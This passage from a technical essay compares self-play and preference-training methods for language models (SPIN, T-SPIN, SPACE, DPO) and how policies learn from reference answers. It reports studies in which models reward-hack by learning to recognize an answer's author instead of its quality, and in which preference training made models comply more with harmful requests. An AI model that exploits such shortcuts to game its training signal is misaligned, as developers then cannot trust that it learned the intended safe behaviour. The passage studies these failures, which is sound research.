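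SPIN's decline after the third round is also weaker evidence of instability than it looks. For that round, the T-SPIN and SPACE papers report identical SPIN scores on all eight benchmarks they share. Two rounds later, the IFEval score is 22.88 in one paper and 11.75 in the other. That 11-point difference changes a ten-benchmark average by 1.1 points, about twice SPIN's whole decline in the table. The average fell in both papers, so the decline may be real, but its size is unreliable.

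*Triplets Better Than Pairs* also reports that T-SPIN can match SFT with a quarter of the reference answers. After two rounds with 50,000 answers, it averaged 42.56, compared with 42.01 for SFT on all 200,000 and 40.65 for SFT on the same 50,000. But this model had already gone through SFT on the full dataset, so the result can't show that 50,000 answers would have been enough. Mistral-7B is a fairer test because it had no such training. On that model, T-SPIN trailed full SFT for three rounds and passed it in the fourth, with 44.90 against 44.17. So the claim holds, but T-SPIN needed four rounds of generation and training to match full SFT with fewer reference answers.

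### When the newer answer is assumed to win

The anchor term adds another assumed label: the latest model's answer beats the initial model's. Nobody compares the two.

The label is right in the paper's printed example, which asks for a thank-you card to an organization that helped in a crisis. The initial model produced a list of ten questions, some of them repeated. After the first round, the model thanked three American charities for their help after Hurricane Katrina. After the second, it wrote five questions followed by a letter that broke off mid-sentence, but even this unfinished letter was better than the initial list of questions. From the third round on, it wrote complete letters.

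The label is less reliable where training makes the model worse. On MUSR, a test of reasoning over long stories such as murder mysteries, Mistral-7B's score fell from 41.27 to 38.46 after five rounds of T-SPIN. If the same happened on training prompts that need this kind of reasoning, the anchor term would often have labeled the worse answer as preferred. The anchor term rewards whatever recent rounds changed, so it could also reinforce a habit like SPIN's lower-case town names.

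A check before training would catch some of these cases. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also takes rejected answers from the initial model, but has the current model score seven of its own answers and seven from the initial model, and keeps a pair only if the chosen answer scores higher. Having the current model judge its own answers is a weakness, but it is still better than making no comparison.

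### Scoring each answer separately

SPACE borrows from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns an unknown distribution by training a classifier to separate its samples from those of a known one. The known distribution here is π_t. For any answer u, let

r(x, u) = log( π(u | x) / π_t(u | x) )

With one model answer for each dataset answer, the loss in *SPACE*, by Wang and colleagues, is

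−log σ( r(x, y) ) − log σ( −r(x, y′) )

Here σ( r(x, u) ) equals π(u | x) / ( π(u | x) + π_t(u | x) ), which is the probability that u came from the dataset if π matches the dataset's distribution. The loss has one part for each answer, and the first part depends only on the dataset's answer.

When both answers are the same text, this loss still depends on r. It is 1.39 when r = 0 and 2.25 when r is 2 or −2, so training on an identical pair keeps the policy close to where it started the round. SPIN's loss would be 0.69 in all three cases.

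Wang and colleagues prove that the policy minimizing their loss is the dataset's distribution p, and that a model which has reached p stays there in the next round. Their proof of the second result treats a model that matches the dataset's distribution as one that writes identical texts. The result still holds because it follows directly from the first, though SPIN has the same property. The theoretical advantage of SPACE is that a perfect round leads straight to p, whereas SPIN with a λ below 1 overshoots. This guarantee assumes unlimited data. In a finite set of long answers, almost every text appears on only one side, and a model can drive the loss towards zero by memorizing which side each text is on. SPACE also still targets the dataset's distribution, so it has the same ceiling as SPIN.

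In practice, SPACE and SPIN differ in how they weight the two answers. At the start of a round, SPACE and SPIN with λ = 1 have the same gradient. Suppose both answers later become less likely, with r = −2 for the dataset's answer and r = −10 for the model's. SPIN's margin is then 8, so the pair has a weight of 0.0003 and barely affects training. SPACE gives the dataset's answer its own weight, σ(2) = 0.88, so training keeps pushing that answer's probability back up.

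On a slightly different set of ten benchmarks, the averages were:

| | Mistral-7B, SPIN | Mistral-7B, SPACE | Zephyr-7B, SPIN | Zephyr-7B, SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.42 | 48.42 | 44.88 | 44.88 |
| Round 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 46.69 | 47.42 |
| Round 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 47.53 | 48.06 |
| Round 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 48.25 | 48.46 |
| Round 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 47.78 | 48.69 |
| Round 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 47.26 | 49.00 |

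On Mistral-7B the advantage is large and appears in the first two rounds, when the model's answers were presumably still far from the dataset's. On Zephyr-7B the two methods score almost the same after three rounds. Generating seven answers per prompt instead of one raised Mistral-7B's first-round score from 50.18 to 51.06, but made no difference by the third round. It also increased the time per round from 4 hours to about 18 on eight H100 GPUs.

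After five rounds on Mistral-7B, T-SPIN scored 45.92 on GSM8K and SPACE scored 46.02, while SPIN scored below 38 in both papers. T-SPIN and SPACE change the loss in quite different ways but got almost the same result, which suggests that they fix the same problem. That problem may well be a fall in the probability of the dataset's answers.

### Higher reward, lower likelihood

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that in the second round of SPIN, for nearly half of the samples, the dataset's answer had a higher reward than the model's answer but a lower log-likelihood under the policy.

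This is partly because SPIN's reward measures how much an answer's log-probability has changed since the start of the round. Suppose the dataset's answer starts at −120 and the model's at −60, which is plausible because a model usually assigns high probability to its own text. If training moves them to −110 and −70, the dataset's answer has gained 10 and the model's has lost 10. The reward is therefore higher for the dataset's answer, as intended, even though the model's answer is still far more likely.

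The measurement also suggests that the gap hadn't closed. If the model had matched the dataset's distribution, both kinds of answer would have had the same average log-likelihood at the start of a round, but the dataset's answers were less likely on average than the model's in the second and third rounds. In the rounds the paper plots, T-SPIN keeps the dataset's answers more likely than the model's, which the paper presents as an advantage. The distributions don't match there either, though the difference may well be useful when the dataset's answers are better.

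The other part is that the reward of the dataset's answers actually fell during SPIN's first round, as Wang and colleagues found. The margin grew only because the reward of the model's own answers fell faster. With SPACE, the reward of the dataset's answers rose in the first round and then stayed near zero.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the preference loss while the chosen answers become less likely on average. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". A language model stores a vector for each token and gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors align with its internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of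 the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may align better with a third token's vector than with the chosen token's.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They sorted two preference datasets by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with more similar pairs, and gained probability in the least similar groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted these changes.

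The effect can undo the purpose of the training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so probability moved from the rejected refusal to harmful answers instead of to the preferred one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

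For SPIN, this suggests that problems can start well before the two answers in any pair are identical. As the model's answers approach the dataset's, the pairs become more similar in this sense, and the loss may increasingly lower the probability of both answers and raise that of other outputs.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another route, the squeezing effect. Suppose that at one position in a rejected answer, the policy gives 90% to a common token, 5% to one that a reference answer might use, 4% to another, and 1% to the rejected token. A large gradient step against the rejected token could change these to 95.8%, 2.3%, 1.8% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains probability, while the reference-like token loses more than half of its share. Since a network uses the same parameters at every position, the step can also lower the probability of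 tokens at similar positions in the chosen answer. If the rejected token is the 90% one, the same step raises the reference-like token slightly, to 5.7%.

Fresh answers from the policy are therefore safer to reject than old ones, which favours SPIN's rounds. But a long round makes even fresh answers unlikely, and Ren and Sutherland find that running DPO on off-policy answers for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. This decline tends to persist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in DPO's first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

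*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that are already unlikely and whose gradients DPO doesn't suppress enough. T-SPIN's anchors seem the most likely to cause it, because the initial model's answers become steadily less likely as training proceeds, but setting α = 1 probably limits the damage. Once y₀ has a log-probability 10 below that of y′, its pair has a weight of about 0.00005, before multiplying by w. The anchor then does no harm, but it also no longer provides the lasting signal that T-SPIN includes it for.

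A reference answer that differs clearly from the policy's own is less prone to displacement than a chosen answer in a pair the policy wrote entirely by itself. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labeled refusals and harmful answers from a varied set of other models, the chosen answers gained probability. But the difference also gives the policy more superficial cues to the reference answer's source.

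*Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the rejected answer similar to the reference answer. The method cuts a segment out of the reference, has a running average of recent policies rewrite it, and puts the result back between the original beginning and end. The policy can't use an opening disclaimer to tell the two answers apart unless the segment includes it. These pairs outperformed SPIN on the paper's benchmarks, although they should do badly according to the edit-distance theory of displacement.

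## A safety-training experiment on superficial cues

When a reference answer reads unlike the policy's own, the policy may learn little beyond telling the two sources apart. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues (not the team behind SPACE) looked for this problem in safety training. They trained the same models on pairs made in seven ways and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. Models trained on pairs with an assumed winner complied far more often than models trained on pairs that someone had judged.

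### Seven ways of making pairs

The experiment used six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model went through SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, and then three passes of DPO over 10,000 pairs. Every version used the same safety prompts, so only the answers and the labels differed.

In three versions, the chosen answer was assumed to be better than the rejected one, which the policy wrote. The chosen answer came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people had picked the better of two model-written answers. Nobody compared the answers from that dataset with the policy's.

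The other four versions relied on comparing answers. In one, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Two more applied the reward model to a pool of answers, one drawing on all six models and the other adding GPT-4o and four larger models. The last used the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, in which neither answer came from the policy.

### Similar benchmarks, different safety

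To check general ability, Wang and colleagues made separate pairs from 10,000 ordinary prompts. For each model, the versions' average scores across five benchmarks differ by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that the problem is specific to safety.

The averages hide differences between benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, all six models scored higher with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen side than with their own ranked answers (0.50 against 0.39 for Mistral-7B v0.3). On MMLU, the same Mistral model scored lower with GPT-4o's answers (0.37 against 0.43). The benchmarks are also mostly multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence about the answers a model writes.

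The safety test consisted of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o graded each response from 1 to 5, and only the worst grade counted as compliance. These are the shares of requests with which each model complied:

| How the pairs were made | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer over own | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
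| GPT-4o's answer over own | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Larger model's answer over own | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Six models' answers, ranked | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Eleven models' answers, ranked | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
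| Own answers, ranked | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

For every model, all three versions with an assumed winner did worse than all four with a comparison. With 100 requests, a rate near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. But the gap between the two groups is too large and too regular to be chance, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with prompts from a second safety dataset. They don't report rates from before DPO, so it isn't clear whether the pairs with an assumed winner made the models less safe or failed to make them safer.

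The claim that a model's own answers are best is less certain. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure that counts a response as compliant unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, the eleven-model pool was best or tied for best with every model. The two measures can differ widely. Mistral v0.1 trained on the original human-labelled pairs complied with 4% of requests according to GPT-4o and 90% according to the phrase count. GPT-4o is probably more accurate, since a model can refuse without using a stock phrase. On both measures, the versions with an assumed winner did worst on average.

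### How a cue starves learning

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to reward hacking. When they paired GPT-4o's answers with the policy's own, the training loss dropped to almost zero within the first few steps and stayed there. With the policy's own ranked answers, the loss fell slowly and remained fairly high. They also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It scored nearly all of GPT-4o's answers close to 1 and nearly all of the policy's answers close to 0. For the policy's own ranked answers, the scores of the chosen and rejected groups overlapped.

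Once the loss is near zero, almost every pair has too little weight in the gradient to teach the policy much more, even if all it has learned is to recognize the author. A small model shows how much learning this can cost. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ in style and in content, and the policy has one adjustable number for each, u for style and v for content. Both start at 0, and the margin is

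m = 3u + v

so a given change in u moves the margin three times as far as the same change in v. Each training step raises u in proportion to 3σ(−m) and v in proportion to σ(−m). This keeps u at three times v, so style always supplies nine tenths of the margin.

Suppose a given amount of training would bring the margin to 4 if the answers differed only in content. When they also differ in style, the same training brings the margin to about 6.35, of which content supplies only 0.63. The loss is then below 0.002, so training appears to have worked. But when the policy ranks two answers in the same style, only the 0.63 counts. This gives the better answer a 65% chance of winning, compared with 98% if the training answers had not differed in style. More training would hardly help, because doubling content's contribution would take over 500 times as long.

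A real language model has billions of parameters, and content doesn't vary along a single scale. Still, any feature that predicts the label in every pair competes with content in this way, and whichever is easier to learn uses up most of the gradient.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the classifier's loss against the compliance rate for every combination of model and dataset. Compliance was lowest where the preferred and rejected responses were moderately separable. The researchers suggest that the policy can rely on style when the responses are very easy to separate, and that great difficulty in separating them means the labels are weak or inconsistent.

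This evidence is only a correlation. The datasets differ in who wrote the answers and how they were labeled, and either difference could affect safety directly. High separability also isn't always a bad sign. If every chosen answer refused a harmful request and every rejected one complied, a linear classifier would probably separate them almost perfectly by detecting refusal, which is what the training is meant to teach. A more informative test would apply the classifier to safe and unsafe answers written by a single author. If it could no longer tell them apart, it must have been relying on who wrote them.

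### What else changed between the versions

Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the policy's own, instead of ranking the policy's own answers, changes two things: another model writes the chosen answer, and nobody checks that it is better. Some rows of the table help separate these changes. The versions with an assumed winner average 0.55, while ranking the policy's own answers gives 0.14. The three versions that compare answers from other models average 0.25, which removes about three quarters of that 0.41 difference.

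The two versions built on PKU-SafeRLHF are the most useful comparison because they share the same chosen answers and differ only in the rejected ones. The mean compliance rate was 0.26 with the dataset's own rejected answers and 0.57 with the policy's answers in their place, so the reference answers can't be the whole problem. This result fits poorly with *What Matters in Data for DPO? (2025)*, which concludes that the quality of the chosen answer drives DPO's results and that the rejected answer matters much less.

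Wang and colleagues describe a version that would isolate the effect of the labels, in which a reward model picks the winner between GPT-4o's answer and the policy's, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it. Even that version would add something besides correct labels, because the reward model contains its own information about what makes an answer safe. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation (2026)* argues that part of the advantage usually credited to on-policy answers may come from having a reward model.

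Another possible explanation, which needs no superficial cue, is that training penalized the policy's own refusals. After SFT on 50,000 safety examples, the policies presumably refused many of the harmful prompts. If the reference answer is always assumed to be better, every one of those refusals becomes the rejected answer, even where the reference answer is less safe. Training then lowers the probability of the wording the policy uses to refuse, and likelihood displacement could make it comply more often, as in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. When a reward model ranks the policy's own answers, good refusals end up on the chosen side. Counting how often the rejected answer was the safer one would show how much this matters.

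Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by removing three possible cues from the pairs with human-chosen answers. Matching the average length of the two sides changed the compliance rate from 0.51 to 0.49. Removing formatting artefacts, such as list symbols and speaker labels, gave 0.60. Keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 found both answers equally relevant to the prompt gave 0.53. The starting rate of 0.51 matches only Llama-2-7B, so the tests probably cover only that model. With 100 requests, any of the three changes could be due to chance, but a fall towards the best version's 0.10 would have been obvious, so none of the three cues is the main cause by itself.

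### How easily text reveals its author

The failed controls almost certainly didn't hide who wrote each answer, so they are weak evidence against the superficial-cue explanation. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from five chatbots. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

They also tried to remove the evidence. With four smaller open models, where guessing would give 25%, the classifier was right 96.3% of the time on ordinary answers. These are its scores after various changes:

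| Change to the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At most 100 words, in one paragraph | 93.0% |
| Plain text, without formatting | 91.4% |
| Another model paraphrases them | 92.2% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |

Even a simple linear model that counted words and two-word phrases reached 83.7%, and a policy trained with DPO can use far subtler patterns. Controlling length and format therefore leaves the author nearly as easy to recognize, so the controls in *More is Less* don't rule out the explanation or identify the cue, if there is one.

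When Sun, Yin and colleagues sampled one model's answers by different methods, however, the classifier could tell the methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training pairs drawn wholly from the policy therefore teach it almost nothing about the source of an answer.

Related models fall in between. With a simpler classifier, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, could tell the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 apart only 61.4% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, reference answers from larger models in the same family as the policy did as badly as GPT-4o's, probably because the policies were base models with a new round of SFT, while the larger models had gone through their makers' own chat training. Sun, Yin and colleagues could tell the base and chat versions of one Qwen model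 apart 96.8% of the time.

It is also easier to tell which model wrote an answer from a pair of answers than from a single text. Modarres and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to identify which of eight model families wrote an answer, with 66.0% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 83.8% when they subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, because much of what remained was the difference between the models. DPO compares two answers to one prompt, which removes the shared topic in much the same way.

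Recent language models can recognize authors without being trained to do so. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts by AI models and asked who wrote them. It named the right company for 99.8% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for only 35.1% of those from eight other companies. Human-written reference answers would be just as easy to recognize. On a large collection of documents, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts.

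SFT on another model's answers can make models harder to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and their classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the strongest models attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, which fits reports that Kimi's and GLM's developers trained on Claude's outputs.

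SFT on the reference answers should therefore make a policy's own answers harder to tell apart from the reference answers, which may have helped SPIN. But Wang and colleagues had trained their models on examples from PKU-SafeRLHF before building pairs from the same dataset, and those pairs still produced the worst average. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs (2026)* cites evidence that even models trained on identical data can remain distinguishable, because training involves randomness.

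### Changing one thing at a time

A recognizable author gives DPO a shortcut, but that doesn't prove DPO takes it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, ran a cleaner test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs that each combined one of its own answers with one from another model. A 70-billion-parameter model had scored every answer, so the label always rested on a judgment. In the first version, either source could win. In the other two, He and colleagues selected pairs in which one source always won. The table compares these with the model before DPO on three benchmarks:

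| | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Own answer always wins | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Other model's answer always wins | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

The score fell 6 points when the policy's own answers were always chosen, so that an answer's source predicted its label. Wrong labels can't easily explain this drop, and neither can suppression of the policy's own answers, since those were the chosen ones. He et al. suggest that the model exploited superficial patterns, and this result is the best evidence for that explanation.

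When the other model's answers were always preferred, the arrangement closest to using reference answers, the loss was 13.5 points and the model was slightly worse than before DPO. The extra loss probably has another cause. He and colleagues blame the pressure against the policy's own outputs, and *Rethinking DPO (2025)* likewise finds, in a small constructed example, that DPO works mostly by lowering the rejected answer's probability.

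Some of the damage could come from wider score gaps rather than from the source of the answers. He and colleagues describe the selected pairs as high-scoring answers against low-scoring ones, so the gaps may have been wider than in the first version. In another of their experiments, wide gaps gave results 5.4 points worse than moderate ones.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) varied how much the two answers in each pair differed. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts, with GPT-4-turbo supplying the chosen answers. In one dataset, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer. In the other, it revised the policy's answer and left most of the text unchanged. In both cases, they assumed without checking that the chosen answer was better.

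They tested the model after each of 18 passes over the data, on two versions of a benchmark of hard questions with known answers. DPO with the fresh answers lowered the score by an average of 6.9 points on the first version and 4.4 on the second. DPO with the revised answers lowered the first score by an average of 1.7 points and raised the second by 2.8. SFT on the fresh answers raised both scores, so those answers contained something useful that the model did not learn through DPO.

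According to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the revised pairs worked better because more of the differences between their two sides concerned quality. They also found that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers changed similarly with both datasets. Likelihood displacement therefore doesn't readily explain why the revised pairs did so much better.

Both experiments give reason to doubt that the problem is specific to safety. They found large losses in general ability, whereas *More is Less* found almost none. Multiple-choice benchmarks may be poor at detecting this kind of damage.

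Training against a superficial cue can also remove a useful behavior. In *Style-Debiased DPO (2026)*, many of the rejected answers in the training pairs were long and correct. A model trained on these pairs with plain DPO answered multiple-choice questions in about 15 words, without giving reasons, because lowering the probability of long answers had also made it less likely to explain.

### When mixing sources helps

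Other experiments contradict the broader advice to train a model only on its own answers. In each, a judge or reward model chose the preferred answer in every pair. He et al. found that training on pairs that combined the policy's answer with another model's beat training on pairs of the policy's own answers by 2.6 points, as long as either answer could be the preferred one.

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) took half the answers from the policy and half from an existing dataset, then ranked them all with one reward model. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4-turbo's, adjusted for length. A Llama-based model that had previously gone through only SFT had a win rate of 15.2% when trained on its own answers, 14.2% on the dataset's and 20.6% on the mixture. The model's own answers helped more with mathematics and coding, while the dataset's helped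 more with creative writing and recommendations.

The best source of answers can also depend on the model being trained. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same model to label pairs built from a model's own answers and pairs built from other models' answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from other models' answers. Zephyr-7B after SFT gained more from other models' answers (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6). The researchers suggest that a model early in preference training needs the variety in other models' answers, while a better-trained one benefits more from its own.

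None of these three experiments measured compliance with harmful requests, so they don't overturn Wang and colleagues' ranking for safety. They suggest that outside answers are useful when they can be either the rejected or the preferred side of a pair.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano (2025)*, NVIDIA drew both sides of each safety pair from the same five open models and filtered the results, so knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't reveal whether it was preferred. However, NVIDIA used special prompts to produce the rejected answers, and these may have left other cues in the text.

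Drawing both answers from the policy doesn't remove every cue either. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* that models drifted over repeated rounds of such training towards whichever features the labels happened to favour. The Japanese model in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report (2026)* was trained on its own answers, scored by a judge, but its developers still discarded safety pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

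## Rewards learned by telling demonstrations from model outputs

When the demonstration is assumed to be the better answer, DPO uses a single loss both to train the policy and to tell demonstrations from model outputs. A developer can instead train a separate discriminator to tell them apart and use its score as the policy's reward. The discriminator is just as exposed to superficial cues as DPO, but the developer can choose which texts it compares and what it sees of them. Researchers have tried to keep the cues out in both ways.

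These methods are a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which takes examples of expert behaviour, called demonstrations, and tries to find a reward under which that behaviour is close to optimal. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) credits this formulation to Ng and Russell in 2000. For a language model, the demonstrations are prompts with reference answers. Many rewards fit any set of demonstrations (a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good), so each method also needs a rule for choosing one.

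### A classifier's score as a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) skips the separate step of recovering a reward. It adapts the idea behind generative adversarial networks by training the learner to produce behavior that a discriminator classifies as the expert's.

For text, write p for the distribution of reference answers and π for the policy. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, the best possible one assigns an answer this probability of being a reference answer:

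D(x, y) = p(y | x) / ( p(y | x) + π(y | x) )

A common choice of reward is log D − log(1 − D), which then equals log( p(y | x) / π(y | x) ). The ideal main player in SPIN gives the same score. In the earlier Southampton example, D is 0.75 for buses, 0.5 for trains and 0.17 for cars, so the rewards are 1.10, 0 and −1.61.

The policy's average reward, −0.58 here, is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to p. It is at most zero, and reaches zero only when the policy matches the dataset. SFT minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) sets out. The two objectives favor different policies when the policy can't match the dataset. SFT's loss is high when the policy gives any reference answer a very low probability, so SFT spreads probability widely. The discriminator's reward is very low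 for answers that the dataset would hardly ever contain, so it tends to concentrate the policy on fewer, safer answers.

All this assumes that the discriminator is retrained as the policy changes. If a developer trains it once and freezes it, the policy gets the highest reward by answering buses every time. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits this. If the penalty has weight λ, the ideal result is the same as that of a perfect round of SPIN, including the overshoot when λ is below 1.

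### When two writers produced the two sides

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, applied this approach to aligning language models and pointed out its main weakness. A classifier that compares reference answers with the policy's may learn to tell them apart by certain verbs or response formats, so it could identify the source of an answer accurately but would be useless as a reward.

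Żołna, Reed and colleagues had described this problem earlier in robotics, in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019). They trained simulated robot arms to imitate human operators, with a discriminator that used camera images to tell the two apart. At first, the discriminator could recognize the human by skill or by irrelevant details, such as the position of other objects in the scene. As the robot became more skilful, skill became less useful for telling them apart, so the discriminator had to rely more on the irrelevant details. If the same holds for text, superficial cues matter most when the policy's answers become as good as the reference answers.

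They fixed this by preventing the discriminator from telling apart the opening frames of human and robot attempts, before either had done anything useful. The robots then matched the human operators on four tasks that the ordinary method failed to solve. An equivalent for text would need passages where the reference writer and the model differ in style but not in quality, and these are harder to find.

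Text discriminators sometimes learn more than style. In *TextGAIL* (2020), a discriminator trained to separate real from generated text picked the sensible ending of a short story 79.1% of the time, while choosing the ending to which a language model gave the higher probability was right 69.6% of the time. But *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports no promising improvement from re-ranking answers on language benchmarks with a discriminator of human and model text.

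### Using the fine-tuned model's answers as positives

Sun and van der Schaar propose training the classifier only on model outputs. They first run SFT on the reference answers, then use the fine-tuned model's outputs as positive examples and outputs from the same model before SFT as negative examples.

They tested this on two sets of prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, although its content filter blocked about 40% of the harmlessness prompts. The policies were small even for 2024: GPT-2 for the Harmless task and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for the Helpful task. To compare rewards, they had the fine-tuned model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N. A separate public reward model then scored the chosen answers. These are the scores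 on the Harmless task:

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Initial model | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Reference answers | Initial model | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Reference answers | Fine-tuned model | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Answers people preferred | Answers people rejected | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 |

When the classifiers were trained with reference answers as positives, the answers they selected got worse as N, the number of answers to choose from, increased. A score unrelated to harmlessness would have given roughly the same result for every N, so these classifiers tended to give higher scores to the more harmful of the fine-tuned model's answers. At N = 50, the answers they selected beat the model's ordinary answer less than 20% of the time, compared with about 80% for the proposed reward.

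Style may not be the only reason. GPT-4's answers scored 1.70 on this task, while the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 1.79 without selection. The classifier trained to tell them apart therefore learned from positives that were, by this measure, slightly worse than its negatives. But that can't explain scores of 1.3, far below GPT-4's. The chosen answers must have resembled GPT-4's in ways that had little to do with harmlessness.

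Sun and van der Schaar had GPT-4 judge the answers chosen by the proposed reward on both tasks. Compared with the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers, these answers won 67.7% of comparisons and lost 17.6% on the Harmless task, and won 93.2% and lost 2.9% on the Helpful task. Compared with answers chosen by the reward model trained on human preferences, they won more often than they lost on the Harmless task (42.2% to 22.7%) and slightly less often than they lost on the Helpful task (31.8% to 38.3%). GPT-4 had also written the reference answers, which may have helped the proposed reward, but matching a preference-based reward without preference labels is still a good result.

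SPIN did worse on the Harmless task, scoring 1.75, 1.75 and 1.77 over three rounds. These scores fall between those of GPT-4's answers and the fine-tuned model's. The theory predicts that training pulls a model toward its dataset's score when the model already outscores the dataset, though the differences here are small.

### What the fine-tuned model's answers leave out

In principle, this arrangement doesn't need a classifier, because one can compute the probability of any answer under both models. The best discriminator's score is

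log( π_SFT(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π₀ the initial one. When Sun and van der Schaar used this formula directly, the result at N = 50 was 2.38, about the same as the classifier's 2.33, but it took more memory and computation.

Apart from the factor β, the formula is DPO's implicit reward with the fine-tuned model as the policy. It measures how much SFT raised an answer's probability. Best-of-N selection by this reward extends the change that SFT made, which is why the selected answers could score well above the positive examples. But the positive examples are only as good as the fine-tuned model. If a reference answer avoids an error that the model still makes after SFT, the error appears in both the positive and the negative examples, so the reward isn't trained to penalize it.

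The reward also reflects style, since SFT teaches style as well as substance. Suppose 20% of the initial model's answers open with a disclaimer, compared with 30% in the dataset, and SFT raises the model's rate to 28%. If the two models differ in nothing else, the reward is higher for every answer with a disclaimer. Best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model would then produce an answer that opens with a disclaimer 99.5% of the time, much as SPIN overshoots with a small λ.

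Sun and van der Schaar probably overstate the case when they call the two sources the same kind of model, since classifiers can usually tell a model from its fine-tuned version easily. A more likely advantage is that the classifier has already seen many answers of the kind it must later rank. A classifier trained on GPT-4's text may rely on features that GPT-2 rarely produces, so its scores for GPT-2's answers would depend on faint traces of those features.

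### Limiting what the classifier sees

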